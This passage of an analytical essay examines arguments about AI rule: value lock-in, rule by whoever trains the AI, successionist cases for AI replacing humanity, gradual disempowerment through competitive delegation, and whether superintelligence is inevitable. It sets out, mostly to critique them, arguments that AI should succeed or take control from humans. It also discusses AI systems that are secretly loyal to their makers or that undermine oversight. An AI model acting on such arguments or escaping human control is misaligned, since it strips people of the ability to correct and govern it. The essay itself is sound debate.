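People who disagree about timing may really disagree about how fast alignment research will advance and how likely a coup is, and nobody has good figures for either. The two are also connected. *Alignment to Evil*, an essay on the dangers of a pause, warns that governments would probably set the terms of any shutdown, and that authoritarians could capture a project created to solve alignment during the pause. The essay offers some reassurance, on the grounds that authoritarians are stupid and alignment demands precision.

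### Lock-in

Even an AI that passed every test and ruled kindly could do lasting harm by freezing the values people gave it. Under this *lock-in*, later generations could not change course even if they came to think those values wrong.

Human rulers have tried this and mostly failed. In 1969 the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor and assured the country that everything was "tied up, and well tied up". After Franco died in 1975, the king supported a move to democracy, and Spaniards approved a democratic constitution in 1978.

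An AI doesn't die, so it need not hand power to a successor with different aims. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI would make it possible to store a detailed description of almost any set of values without error, and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years. Copies of the AI could check one another against the original and correct any change. The technique would work equally well for good and bad values.

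An AI ruler's good intentions would not be much protection against moral mistakes. In 1900 hardly any country let women vote in national elections, and many thoughtful people saw nothing wrong with that. An AI faithfully aligned with the public opinion of the time would have kept it that way. People today are probably making equally serious mistakes without knowing which of their beliefs are wrong.

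A designer could tell the AI to keep learning about morality and update its values, as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition tries to do. But then people would need a way to tell moral progress from a malfunction. If the AI announced that humans matter less than everyone thought, it might have learned something or it might have malfunctioned, and people who had given up the power to remove it could do nothing in either case.

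Some lock-in seems desirable. Few people would regret a permanent end to slavery, and constitutions make some rights hard to repeal. But judges and officials apply constitutions, and they can interpret old words in new ways. A short list of permanent prohibitions, with everything else left open, would carry less risk than a complete set of values for running a civilisation.

### Whose rule it would be

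Somebody has to choose the values an AI starts with, and at present a few companies do. A common objection to AI rule is therefore that it would really be rule by whoever trained the AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first AIs with general human abilities will probably be aligned to take orders, and that the people in charge of building them like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. *The Alignment Trap* asks of any controllable AI, "controllable by whom, and aligned with whose values?"

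An obedient AI would also remove an old limit on tyranny. A dictator needs the help of thousands of people and can never fully trust them, so Stalin's suspicion of his subordinates had some basis. *Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing a society run by machines, makes a similar point about democracies. Employees can refuse an illegal order or report it to the public, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament during a coup by hardliners, and the coup collapsed within days. A fully automated army would carry out such an order unless someone had designed it to refuse.

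Defenders of AI rule can reply that a ruler with its own principles would not be controlled by its makers. Under Anthropic's published constitution, for example, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. If training in such principles worked, the AI would refuse a chief executive who ordered it to rig an election, just as it would refuse anyone else. The makers would still have chosen the principles, but they could no longer give the orders, much as the people who draft a constitution have no special authority over the courts that apply it.

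But this reply faces the same dilemma over retraining as President Claude, because a would-be dictator who could retrain the AI could keep changing its principles until it obeyed. Outsiders would also have to establish that the AI had the principles its makers advertised and was not secretly loyal to its makers.

Anthropic's constitution addresses part of this dilemma by distinguishing refusal from resistance. Claude may decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not undermine legitimate human oversight, for example by preventing people from shutting it down or retraining it. A dictator in full control of the company could still replace the model, but retraining takes time and needs staff, some of whom might object or alert the public.

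An AI can restrain a ruler by refusing orders, without governing itself. For example, the software in a tax office could refuse to draw up a list of the president's critics to audit, and voters could still replace both the president and the software.

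## The claim that AI should succeed humanity

Even the AI that Alexander calls "God" is supposed to look after people, so it would have failed if they died out under its rule. Successionists care about which minds exist in the future and how well those minds live, and some would count a world where AI had replaced humans as a success.

The view that AI should govern for people and the view that it should succeed them can recommend opposite things. Suppose the electricity that heats a city could instead run a billion happy digital minds. An AI that governed for the residents would keep heating the city, but a successionist has to consider whether the electricity would be better used to run the digital minds.

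### Children, torches and bootloaders

Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's offspring. In a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he says they don't alarm him as they do others, because they will be "ourselves in more potent form". Parents expect their children to outlive them, so on this view it is no tragedy if the machines outlive humanity.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. He compares AI to children, whom we teach but who "grow into their own beings". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole. He predicted that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. Sutton said people can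 choose whether to feel proud of AIs as their descendants or horrified by them.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so wise that people would gladly let it "(not humanity) determine the future path of life itself", according to a Wired passage reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that at a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, he called consciousness a flame and humanity the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? By that standard, even a very clever AI would be a disaster if it felt nothing.

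Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is less demanding. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, trusts the universe's tendency to produce more intelligent systems and wants to speed it up. He writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he writes in his manifesto that humans "will always be the masters of technology".

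In Arena's *The Silicon Man* (2026), Ginevra Lily Davis argues that humanity's purpose is to create its replacement. "Man evolved to mine the silicon," she writes. She compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. She takes some comfort in the idea that a superintelligence trained on nearly everything people have written would carry traces of them. A researcher at a major AI company told a Vox reporter much the same over drinks, and said he was "okay" with humans not surviving.

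### Page, Musk and a change of tone

Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk, testifying on 28 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, traced the company's founding to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page during a quarrel over this idea. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

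Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, since he was presenting himself to a jury as humanity's defender. But the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, also reports the insult in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's version, Page thought digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and would almost certainly turn out well if people left it free. That is a more hopeful view than the one in Musk's testimony. The date of the quarrel is also uncertain, as Vox gives 2015 and Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk gives 2013.

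Musk's remarks have become friendlier to succession. On 3 August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". On 2 April 2025 he again said this looked increasingly likely, but no longer said he hoped otherwise. On 5 October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took this to mean that AI should replace humanity. Teslo thinks Musk has come to accept the possibility.

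The post doesn't quite say that. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that Musk was still warning about AI's dangers. In an interview with Isaacson broadcast on 20 October, he said that humans could not expect to control machines vastly cleverer than themselves. According to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said a superintelligence would treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. The comparison suggests that people would lose control of their future but survive.

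### Shiller's argument

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller (*Bioethics*, 2017), makes the most careful case for replacement. Its argument has four premises.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, but without ageing, cruelty and other human troubles. These beings could have much better lives than ours.
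2. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support more good lives if people devoted them to artificial beings.
4. Our attachment to our own species is not a weighty enough reason to refuse.

Shiller concludes that we should "engineer the extinction of the human race". He rules out force and suicide, and he would not forbid anyone to have children. Humanity would die out as each generation had fewer children. He leaves open whether people have a duty to do this or it would merely be "the good and decent thing".

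Shiller supports the second premise with climate change. Most people think it wrong to burn fuel for a small gain now if it will do far greater damage to people born in two centuries. But energy policy affects who meets whom and which children they have, so many of the people living on the damaged planet would never have existed under a different policy. It is therefore hard to say that burning the fuel made them worse off. Shiller argues that the wrong must lie in choosing a worse future over a better one, and that keeping humanity going when better lives are possible would be wrong for the same reason.

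One alternative to replacing humans is to improve them. Shiller replies that it is probably easier to design a good mind from scratch than to repair one that evolution built, and that even perfected humans would need farmland. He adds that if a good life requires obstacles, designers could give the new minds some, such as gambling problems or neurotic failures in love. Kulveit answers that people are still far from the limits of their intelligence and wisdom, alone or together, and that a wiser humanity could decide later whether AI should succeed it.

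### Whether the successors would feel anything

The first premise fails if the artificial beings are not conscious. They might write novels and run a civilisation without feeling anything, and then nobody would enjoy the better lives that humanity had made way for. Nick Bostrom has compared such a world to a Disneyland with no children.

Shiller expects machines to be conscious because neurons control what we do and artificial parts can increasingly do what neurons do. A machine built from such parts should be able to behave as we do, and we think other animals have experiences because they too behave like us as a result of similar processes. He admits that the question is open and calls it "very reasonable" to hold that we could never know.

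Language models have made behaviour weaker evidence of consciousness. They learned to talk about feelings from people who had them, so they can describe grief convincingly whether or not they feel any. In January 2026, Shiller and colleagues published an attempt to weigh the evidence across rival theories of consciousness. They found that the evidence counted against consciousness in 2024 language models, though not decisively.

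People could study whether AIs are conscious before AIs replace humanity, and waiting would only delay the successors. Someone might argue that even a small chance of consciousness is enough to justify replacement. If artificial lives would be ten times as good as human ones, and there is a one in five chance that the AIs are conscious, replacement doubles expected welfare. It also has a four in five chance of leaving a world with no welfare at all, and nobody who could notice the mistake.

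### What the last humans would give up

Because Shiller rules out killing, his argument doesn't sacrifice existing lives for future ones. But people alive today would still lose something if they want grandchildren or want humanity to continue. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that much of what we do would seem pointless if we knew nobody would come after us. If he is right, the loss to the last generations would not be small, and the second premise would not apply.

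Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests that these offspring could make our lives more meaningful by being the ones who come after us. That might satisfy a composer who hopes for future listeners, but it would offer less to a cancer researcher, since the machines won't get cancer.

Some philosophers also deny that we have reason to create happy beings at all. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". If so, we don't owe it to anyone to create a utopia of artificial minds. But on Narveson's view, it is hard to explain why it is wrong to leave a damaged planet to people who would not otherwise exist. A more moderate position is that causing misery is worse than failing to create bliss, though Shiller doubts that anyone can make that distinction clearly when different choices produce different people.

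The argument from scarce resources doesn't require extinction either. Shiller allows that a "token number" of humans might remain for the sake of diversity. If artificial beings spread into space, even eight billion people would use only a tiny share of the available resources.

Shiller's ban on force also makes extinction unlikely, because a few communities that went on having children would keep the species alive. But Kulveit expects succession to come mainly through "force or trickery", which Shiller's argument does not defend. Kulveit also accuses successionists of defending the idea that some kind of succession might one day be good, then treating this as support for whatever the AI companies are likely to produce.

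### Prejudice or loyalty

Page's insult comes from the debate about animals. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it as a name for caring less about a being's suffering because of its species. If an AI can suffer, ignoring its pain because it runs on silicon would be the same mistake. Shiller goes further and compares attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

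People can want their own kind to continue without caring less about anyone's suffering. A couple who want a child of their own have not wronged the happier child somebody else might have raised with the same money. In "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decide that the world would be better without us. He thought "Which side are you on?" was the right question to ask a human who was tempted to agree with them.

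Racists have also appealed to loyalty, but their loyalty was wrong largely because of what they did to people who already existed. Someone who declines to create a successor takes nothing from anyone. The defence would be weaker if billions of conscious AIs existed and humans were keeping resources the AIs needed. Humans would then owe them a fair share, but still much less than everything.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox report, rejects ranking species from a cosmic standpoint. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". If so, successionists can't simply assume that the machines would be more valuable from that standpoint. But her argument doesn't show that humans matter more, since the artificial beings would presumably be valuable to themselves too.

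### Following evolution

Davis and Verdon argue instead that AI should succeed humanity because evolution or physics is heading that way. Davis compares humanity to a finch's curved beak, whose purpose is to crack nuts even though nobody designed it. But finches have such beaks because earlier finches that cracked more nuts left more young. No prehistoric human had more children because their distant descendants would build computers. By that comparison, AI is a by-product of human intelligence rather than its purpose.

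Davis recognizes that having a purpose would not be enough. She discusses a thought experiment by Robert Nozick in which people learn that aliens bred humanity for food. That would explain why we exist, but hardly anyone would be inspired to fulfil that purpose. Her argument therefore also requires the superintelligence to be good, a condition she calls the "most tenuous" part of her case. If we knew that it would be good, we would have a reason to build it regardless of evolution.

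Verdon's version relies on a theory from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and turn it into disorder. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't show that people should help the process along. A forest fire also turns stored energy into disorder, and nobody has a duty to help it spread. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley made the general point in 1893, when he observed that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do.

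### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks people adopt successionism largely because it relieves an uncomfortable tension. Many who build AI know the arguments that it could destroy humanity, but want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, and want to be on the winning side. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir lets them see themselves as heroes and humanity's replacement as progress. Kulveit expects this belief to appeal most to people close to AI development, and to become more appealing as more powerful AI approaches.

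Commenters on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. One pointed out that the same kind of explanation applies to Kulveit's own side, since worrying about AI can give people the flattering sense of knowing an important secret. Kulveit replied that ethics and the far future are so hard to reason about that clever people can find impressive arguments for almost anything. He added that "close to zero philosophers" endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind.

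Shiller is a philosopher, though his version of the claim, in which humanity gives way voluntarily, differs from most of those Kulveit discusses. He published it years before today's AI boom, so his argument needs an answer on its merits. Kulveit gives several answers in an appendix, but no data for his account of why the view spreads. A survey could test that account by comparing staff at AI companies with engineers elsewhere.

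### How many people believe it

Estimates of how common the view is are based mostly on parties and conversations. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that about 100 people attended a symposium Faggella held in San Francisco in June 2025. Vox found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the New York event and concluded that successionism is "not a fringe view". But people attend such events out of curiosity or to argue. One speaker in New York, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain a tool.

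Other observers think the group is smaller. Teslo has heard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she doesn't think the position is common. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes a "growing, but still small" group that he once belonged to. None of them bases the estimate on a survey.

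Torres, in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), argues that the label obscures a larger group in Silicon Valley who reject rule by alien machines but still want our biological species to be replaced. They hope to merge with AI or upload their minds to computers, so the successors would be altered versions of themselves.

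## The claim that superintelligence must end up in charge

Few people who expect AI to take charge hope that it will replace humanity, and many would rather it did not take charge at all. They argue that companies, armies and governments that insist on human decisions will lose to competitors that let AI decide, so AI will end up making every important decision even if nobody wants that.

The argument relies on competition because intelligence alone doesn't bring power. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues who had worked on the atomic bomb signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. They understood the bomb better than any politician, but politicians made the decision, and the petition never reached Truman. A government might likewise treat a superintelligence as an expert whose advice it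 can ignore. If the argument from competition is right, a government that kept ignoring that advice would fall behind rivals that followed it.

### What a human check costs

Suppose an insurer lets an AI settle claims and pays a person to check each decision. The checker catches half of the AI's mistakes but also wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its correct decisions. If the AI gets 100 claims in every 1,000 wrong, the checker removes 50 mistakes and adds 18, so the check is useful. If a better AI gets only 10 wrong, the same checker removes 5 mistakes and adds about 20. The check now raises the number of errors from 10 to about 25. A rival that dropped the check would make fewer errors, spend less and pay customers sooner.

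Chess went through something like this. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any team of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Knowing when to trust the machine helped a great deal then. But chess programs kept improving until a human partner added almost nothing, and a person who overrules one today usually picks a worse move.

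Armies have the same problem and less time to deal with it. Mills notes that Amodei told CBS in February 2026 that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described a similar pull on organisations of every kind. Opposing a handover is easy in principle, roon wrote, but organisations "converge to bringing it about faster and giving more of oneself to it", whatever their original goal.

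### From one company to a whole country

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines this pressure across a whole society. It argues that humans could permanently lose influence even if no AI seeks power and there is no sudden takeover.

They start from the reasons why institutions serve people. They think voting and consumer choice are two of these reasons, but that much depends on institutions needing people. An economy needs workers and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep the population healthy and educated. If AI can do nearly everything people do for these institutions, and do it better or more cheaply, that reason disappears.

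Suppose a freight company buys an AI to suggest prices and routes. At first its dispatchers check every suggestion before approving it. They find less and less to change, and while they are checking, rivals whose AIs quote a price in seconds win the contracts. So the owner lets the AI accept small jobs by itself, and later all jobs. She can still go back to the old system at any time.

A few years later the lorries drive themselves and the dispatchers have found other work. The AI negotiates with the customers' AIs, and the terms change every hour. The bank lends to the company on condition that the AI stays in charge, because freight companies run by humans go bankrupt more often. The owner can still legally switch the AI off, but nobody is left who could run the company without it, and the bank would call in its loan. She may be richer than ever, but hardly anything she decides affects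 what the company does.

The drivers have lost political power as well as their wages. In September 2000, British hauliers and farmers angry about fuel taxes blockaded refineries. Most of the country's petrol stations ran dry within about a week, and that November the government announced tax concessions. Driverless lorries wouldn't take part in such a blockade. The government of the imaginary country also used to tax the drivers' pay. It now mostly taxes the profits of companies run by AI, so it has less to fear from its citizens and more from the companies.

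Voters grow uneasy, and a party wins an election by promising to put human managers back in charge of freight. The companies warn of empty shelves and say they may move abroad. The transport ministry's own AI, which drafts the rules because officials can no longer keep up with the industry, agrees that the law would be expensive. Voters' AI assistants tell them much the same. All these forecasts may be honest and correct. Parliament passes the law but exempts "routine decisions", and the exemption soon covers nearly every decision.

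Each AI in this story did what its owner wanted, and the owners wanted to stay in business, so better alignment in the usual sense would not have prevented the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressures in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another, so that people who try to use the state to protect their jobs find that companies have already gained influence over it. They argue that the loss could become "effectively irreversible".

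The claim about taxes resembles an older one about oil. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to have less democratic governments, perhaps partly because rulers funded by oil do not need their citizens' taxes. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But oil-rich countries still needed people for nearly everything except pumping oil, so their history is weak evidence about a state that needed people for almost nothing.

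### The dispute of autumn 2026

The public quarrel over this prediction mixes statements by named people with reports from unnamed ones and guesses about what somebody privately believes.

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy before joining OpenAI, said at Harvard on 22 October, "I despise the silent consensus," according to The Harvard Crimson. He complained that the industry had given little thought to how institutions should work alongside AI, and urged people to use it to expand their own abilities. OpenAI published the lecture as an essay on 18 November, with a note that Ball was speaking for himself.

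Teslo had meanwhile described the same resignation from the outside, in an essay of 11 November that draws on what she heard in San Francisco. Those conversations are good evidence that some people who build AI expect to lose control to it, but they are a weak basis for her estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community hold this view. According to Williams, she thinks it is even more common inside the companies. Teslo also warns that people close to a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society.

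Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, told an interviewer that nearly everyone on Earth would become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare, according to Teslo's later article on the polls. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said. His prediction is about work, and he could believe it without wanting AI to govern.

Mills's report of 25 November based its main claim, about what some Anthropic employees think, on unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. She also set out the argument for handing authority to AI, which is that just as it makes sense for people to drive much less once driverless cars are clearly safer, refusing to let AI take control starts to look irrational or even unethical once it prevents disasters better than any person. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often spoken in favor of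 human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Her article didn't say how many employees hold this view. Its headline, about "surrendering human free will", greatly overstated the view she attributed to them, which was that humanity should give up "some decision-making power". Mowshowitz called the framing uncharitable at best.

Anthropic's competitors were willing to be quoted by name. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written after Anthropic's mathematical breakthrough that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Both may well have been sincere, but they also gain customers and political goodwill if the public thinks a rival wants machines to rule. According to Mowshowitz, talk of "top AI executives" pushing back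 mostly referred to a talking point that OpenAI often spreads.

Amodei replied the same day, a week after Anthropic had gone public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as refusing to give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of efficiency or security. He accused other executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei. Five days later, OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on AI capability.

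As The Straits Times pointed out, Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In one of them, from 2024, he predicted that AI systems could lead scientific research and give orders to humans, as a professor does to graduate students. But he has also said that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even when humans make worse decisions. None of the remarks that Mills collected calls for AI to have ultimate power over society.

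Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, also denied and disavowed the silent consensus, Mowshowitz reports.

Williams did not believe Amodei's denial. His *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) had already argued in November that effective altruism, a movement with many members at Anthropic, was too open to handing the future to AI. He now called it a "reasonable inference" that Amodei supports handover, based on Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. But colleagues' statements are weak evidence of what Amodei thinks. Mowshowitz, who dislikes Anthropic's plan, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record.

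The journalist Garrison Lovely sets aside what Amodei privately believes. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that Amodei cannot claim to take a democratic approach while building machines that can replace people, because nobody voted for companies to build them. This is a serious complaint about how companies are building AI, but it applies just as much to OpenAI and Meta.

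A person can also sincerely oppose a handover while helping to bring one about. Amodei accepts that AI should complete many tasks from beginning to end but rejects government by AI. In the freight story, people approved one task after another and never chose government by AI. Whether his position is tenable therefore depends less on his sincerity than on whether societies can delegate most of their tasks and stay in control overall.

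### Jobs as evidence

Ball doubts the prediction mainly because AI has changed society less than believers expected. He told his Harvard audience that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, believers would probably have predicted far more joblessness and a much greater loss of human power. Nobody can check that, but some real predictions did overestimate AI's effect. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists.

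Employment may be a poor warning sign, however, because a job could look secure until shortly before it disappears. Suppose an accountant's job consists of ten tasks and AI can do nine of them. She can now serve many more clients, and each still needs her for the tenth task, so she may earn more than before. Once AI can do that task too, the clients no longer need her.

Ball's evidence therefore counts against people who expected mass unemployment by now, but much less against a prediction about superintelligence, which by definition could do nearly all the tasks. Ball conceded part of this at Harvard, where he warned that people might have to give up many of the basic principles of liberalism if companies run by AI begin to beat human competitors.

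To make his case, Ball would need to show that people stay in charge where AI is already very good, not only that they still have jobs. The AI companies are probably the best place to look. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but engineers may still decide what it should build and reject bad work. We would learn more if they stopped rejecting anything, or if a team that stopped fell behind. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research wants governments to get reports on how much of this work the companies have automated.

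Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, object to the picture of AI behind the prediction. Their *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) traces that picture to 1990s science fiction and denies that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". In 2025, they and two co-authors had argued in *Science* that large AI models are less like intelligent agents than like print, markets and bureaucracies, which organise information that people have produced. If so, an office run by AI would still depend on people. This account fits a chatbot that summarises documents quite well, but it is less convincing for a system that can prove a theorem mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

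### Whether competition leaves a choice

Keeping humans in charge puts a company at a competitive disadvantage only if its rivals can do without them. Large passenger jets can land themselves in fog, but aviation regulators still require two pilots in the cockpit. Every airline pays for the second pilot, so none loses business over it. A country could likewise require every insurer to have a person approve each refusal, and the customers would pay a little more.

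Countries have no regulator above them, so the pressure on them is harder to remove. But states can survive for a long time while governing badly. North Korea has been desperately poor for decades and still exists, partly because it has nuclear weapons and Chinese support. A democracy that kept important decisions in human hands might similarly grow more slowly than its neighbours but survive, as long as it could defend itself. People who think AI rule is unavoidable have to show that keeping humans in control would destroy a state, not just make it poorer. War gives them the best chance of showing this, because a superintelligence on one side might make the other side's existing deterrent useless.

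Parekh doubts that one or two AIs will run everything, and expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people. In the final part of his series, he says that over the next decade control is more likely to pass to a few humans than to an AI, because a handful of companies and governments will write the rules. He had compared essays and statements by 14 leading voices on AI and found that 12 assumed, in one way or another, that a small group would decide.

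Spreading AI widely would make it harder for one machine or one company to rule, but it would not remove the pressure to delegate decisions to AI and might increase it. Suppose everyone looking for a flat has an AI agent that can read a lease and sign it within seconds. Anyone who takes a day to decide will lose the flat, so people will let their agents sign. Even if every agent serves its user faithfully, people lose the chance to think it over. A law that made landlords wait two days before choosing a tenant would restore that chance. The future Parekh describes would therefore require many such rules, and governments able to enforce them against companies that gain from speed.

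Mowshowitz thinks nobody has found an arrangement that works, other than not building superintelligence. The other alternatives to a handover that he has seen either involve something worse or would not last long. He writes that most leaders of AI companies know a handover is unpopular and a bad solution, but they have no better one and hope wiser AIs will help them find one later.

This is a claim about every possible plan, so a single good plan would refute it, and he can support it only by examining the plans people offer. He says he would welcome a good one. Anyone proposing one would have to explain why a government or company that broke the rules to gain an advantage would fail, and how people would know that the humans officially in charge were still making the decisions.

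His own solution also has to meet part of that test. Countries that could stop one another from building superintelligence might also be able to agree that humans must approve certain decisions, which would take away much of the advantage of delegating them. But human approval would probably be harder to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre to check that nobody is training a huge AI model, but a minister's signature doesn't show whether the minister thought about the recommendation before signing it.

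## What it means to call superintelligence inevitable

Mowshowitz's solution, not building superintelligence, works only if people can choose not to build it. Many in the industry say people can't, because superintelligence is inevitable. But "inevitable" has several meanings, and it is easy to argue for a weak one and then draw a conclusion that requires a strong one.

### Inevitable for whom, and by when

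An outcome is inevitable for a group if it will happen no matter what that group chooses. A rise in bus fares may be inevitable for a passenger but not for the council that sets the fares.

An outcome can be almost certain without being inevitable in this sense. The bakers of Paris will sell bread tomorrow, and anyone would bet on it, but they could all stay in bed. Suppose that there is a 95 per cent chance that governments will leave the AI companies alone, and that superintelligence would then arrive within twenty years with a probability of 95 per cent. Otherwise governments jointly forbid it, which cuts the probability to 10 per cent. The overall chance is

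0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9075,

or about 91 per cent. A forecaster could fairly call superintelligence very likely, but it would not be inevitable for the governments, whose decision moves the probability from 95 per cent to 10.

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, make the claim plainly in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025): "Autonomous agents that fully substitute for human labor will inevitably be created." Agents that could do every job, including a government minister's, would be superintelligent or close to it. The table shows what the quoted sentence could mean.

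| Reading of "inevitably" | What the sentence then claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Nothing in physics or engineering rules such agents out | A barrier that no design could get round |
| Likely | Companies will probably build them, given how companies and governments behave now | A change in that behaviour, or years without progress |
| Likely unless people coordinate | No company or country can prevent them alone, but enough of them together could | One country preventing them alone |
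| Sure to come at some date | Somebody will build them eventually, in five years or five hundred | Hardly anything that a person alive today could observe |
| Inevitable for humanity | No choice open to people, even jointly, would prevent them | One workable choice that would |

Mechanize's founders accept that bans and regulation can slow a technology, but write that such efforts "will only delay the inevitable". So they are mainly claiming that AI agents are sure to arrive eventually. Yet they conclude that the "only real choice" is to hasten the agents or wait for others to build them. That fairly describes the choice facing one small company, whose closure would hardly matter. But governments can also choose to delay the agents, and a delay from 2030 to 2100 would make a great difference to nearly everyone now alive.

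*On Inevitability*, Borretti's August 2026 essay, criticizes this shift from "eventually" to "now". Borretti argues that almost anything will happen given enough time, including human extinction, but that this is no reason to bring it about sooner. He parodies the reasoning as "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" He suggests replacing "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years, so that anyone making the claim has to name a date.

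A defender of inevitability might say that a worldwide ban shouldn't count as an option because it isn't realistic. Sometimes that only means that governments won't want a ban, which doesn't show that they couldn't impose one. But humanity has no common government and can act together only through agreements among states, so whether superintelligence is inevitable for humanity depends largely on whether such agreements are possible.

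### Why call a doctor?

Ancient philosophers argued over a similar confusion. In *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, Cicero reports what they called the *idle argument*. According to the argument, fate has already settled whether you will recover from an illness. The outcome will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

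The Greek philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He said that some events will happen whatever anyone does, but others are fated together with the actions that bring them about. If Laius is fated to have a son, he is also fated to sleep with a woman, and it would be absurd to say that he will have the son either way. Likewise, if the patient is fated to recover by calling the doctor, the call is fated too.

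The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that even if earlier causes have already settled that a patient will recover, it can still be true that she would die without treatment. Cicero's example of a simple event is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this "quite inapt", because the day depends on what Socrates does. A better example is that Socrates will die at some time.

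The sceptic Carneades objected that if earlier causes fix everything, they also fix the decision to call the doctor, and nothing is in our power. That dispute about free will continues, but we don't need to settle it to assess the argument about superintelligence. We only need to ask whether the outcome would be different if people acted differently.

Unlike an asteroid on course for Earth, superintelligence will arrive only if people pay for it, make the chips, supply the electricity and write the code. Few who call it inevitable would deny this. They mean that somebody will always be willing to do the work, so if one developer stopped, others would continue. Stopping all of them might prevent superintelligence, so the question is whether anyone could do that.

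### Bostrom's conjecture

The most careful argument that somebody always will is the *technological completion conjecture* in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom proposes that if research and development "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain all "important basic capabilities" that some physically possible technology could give them.

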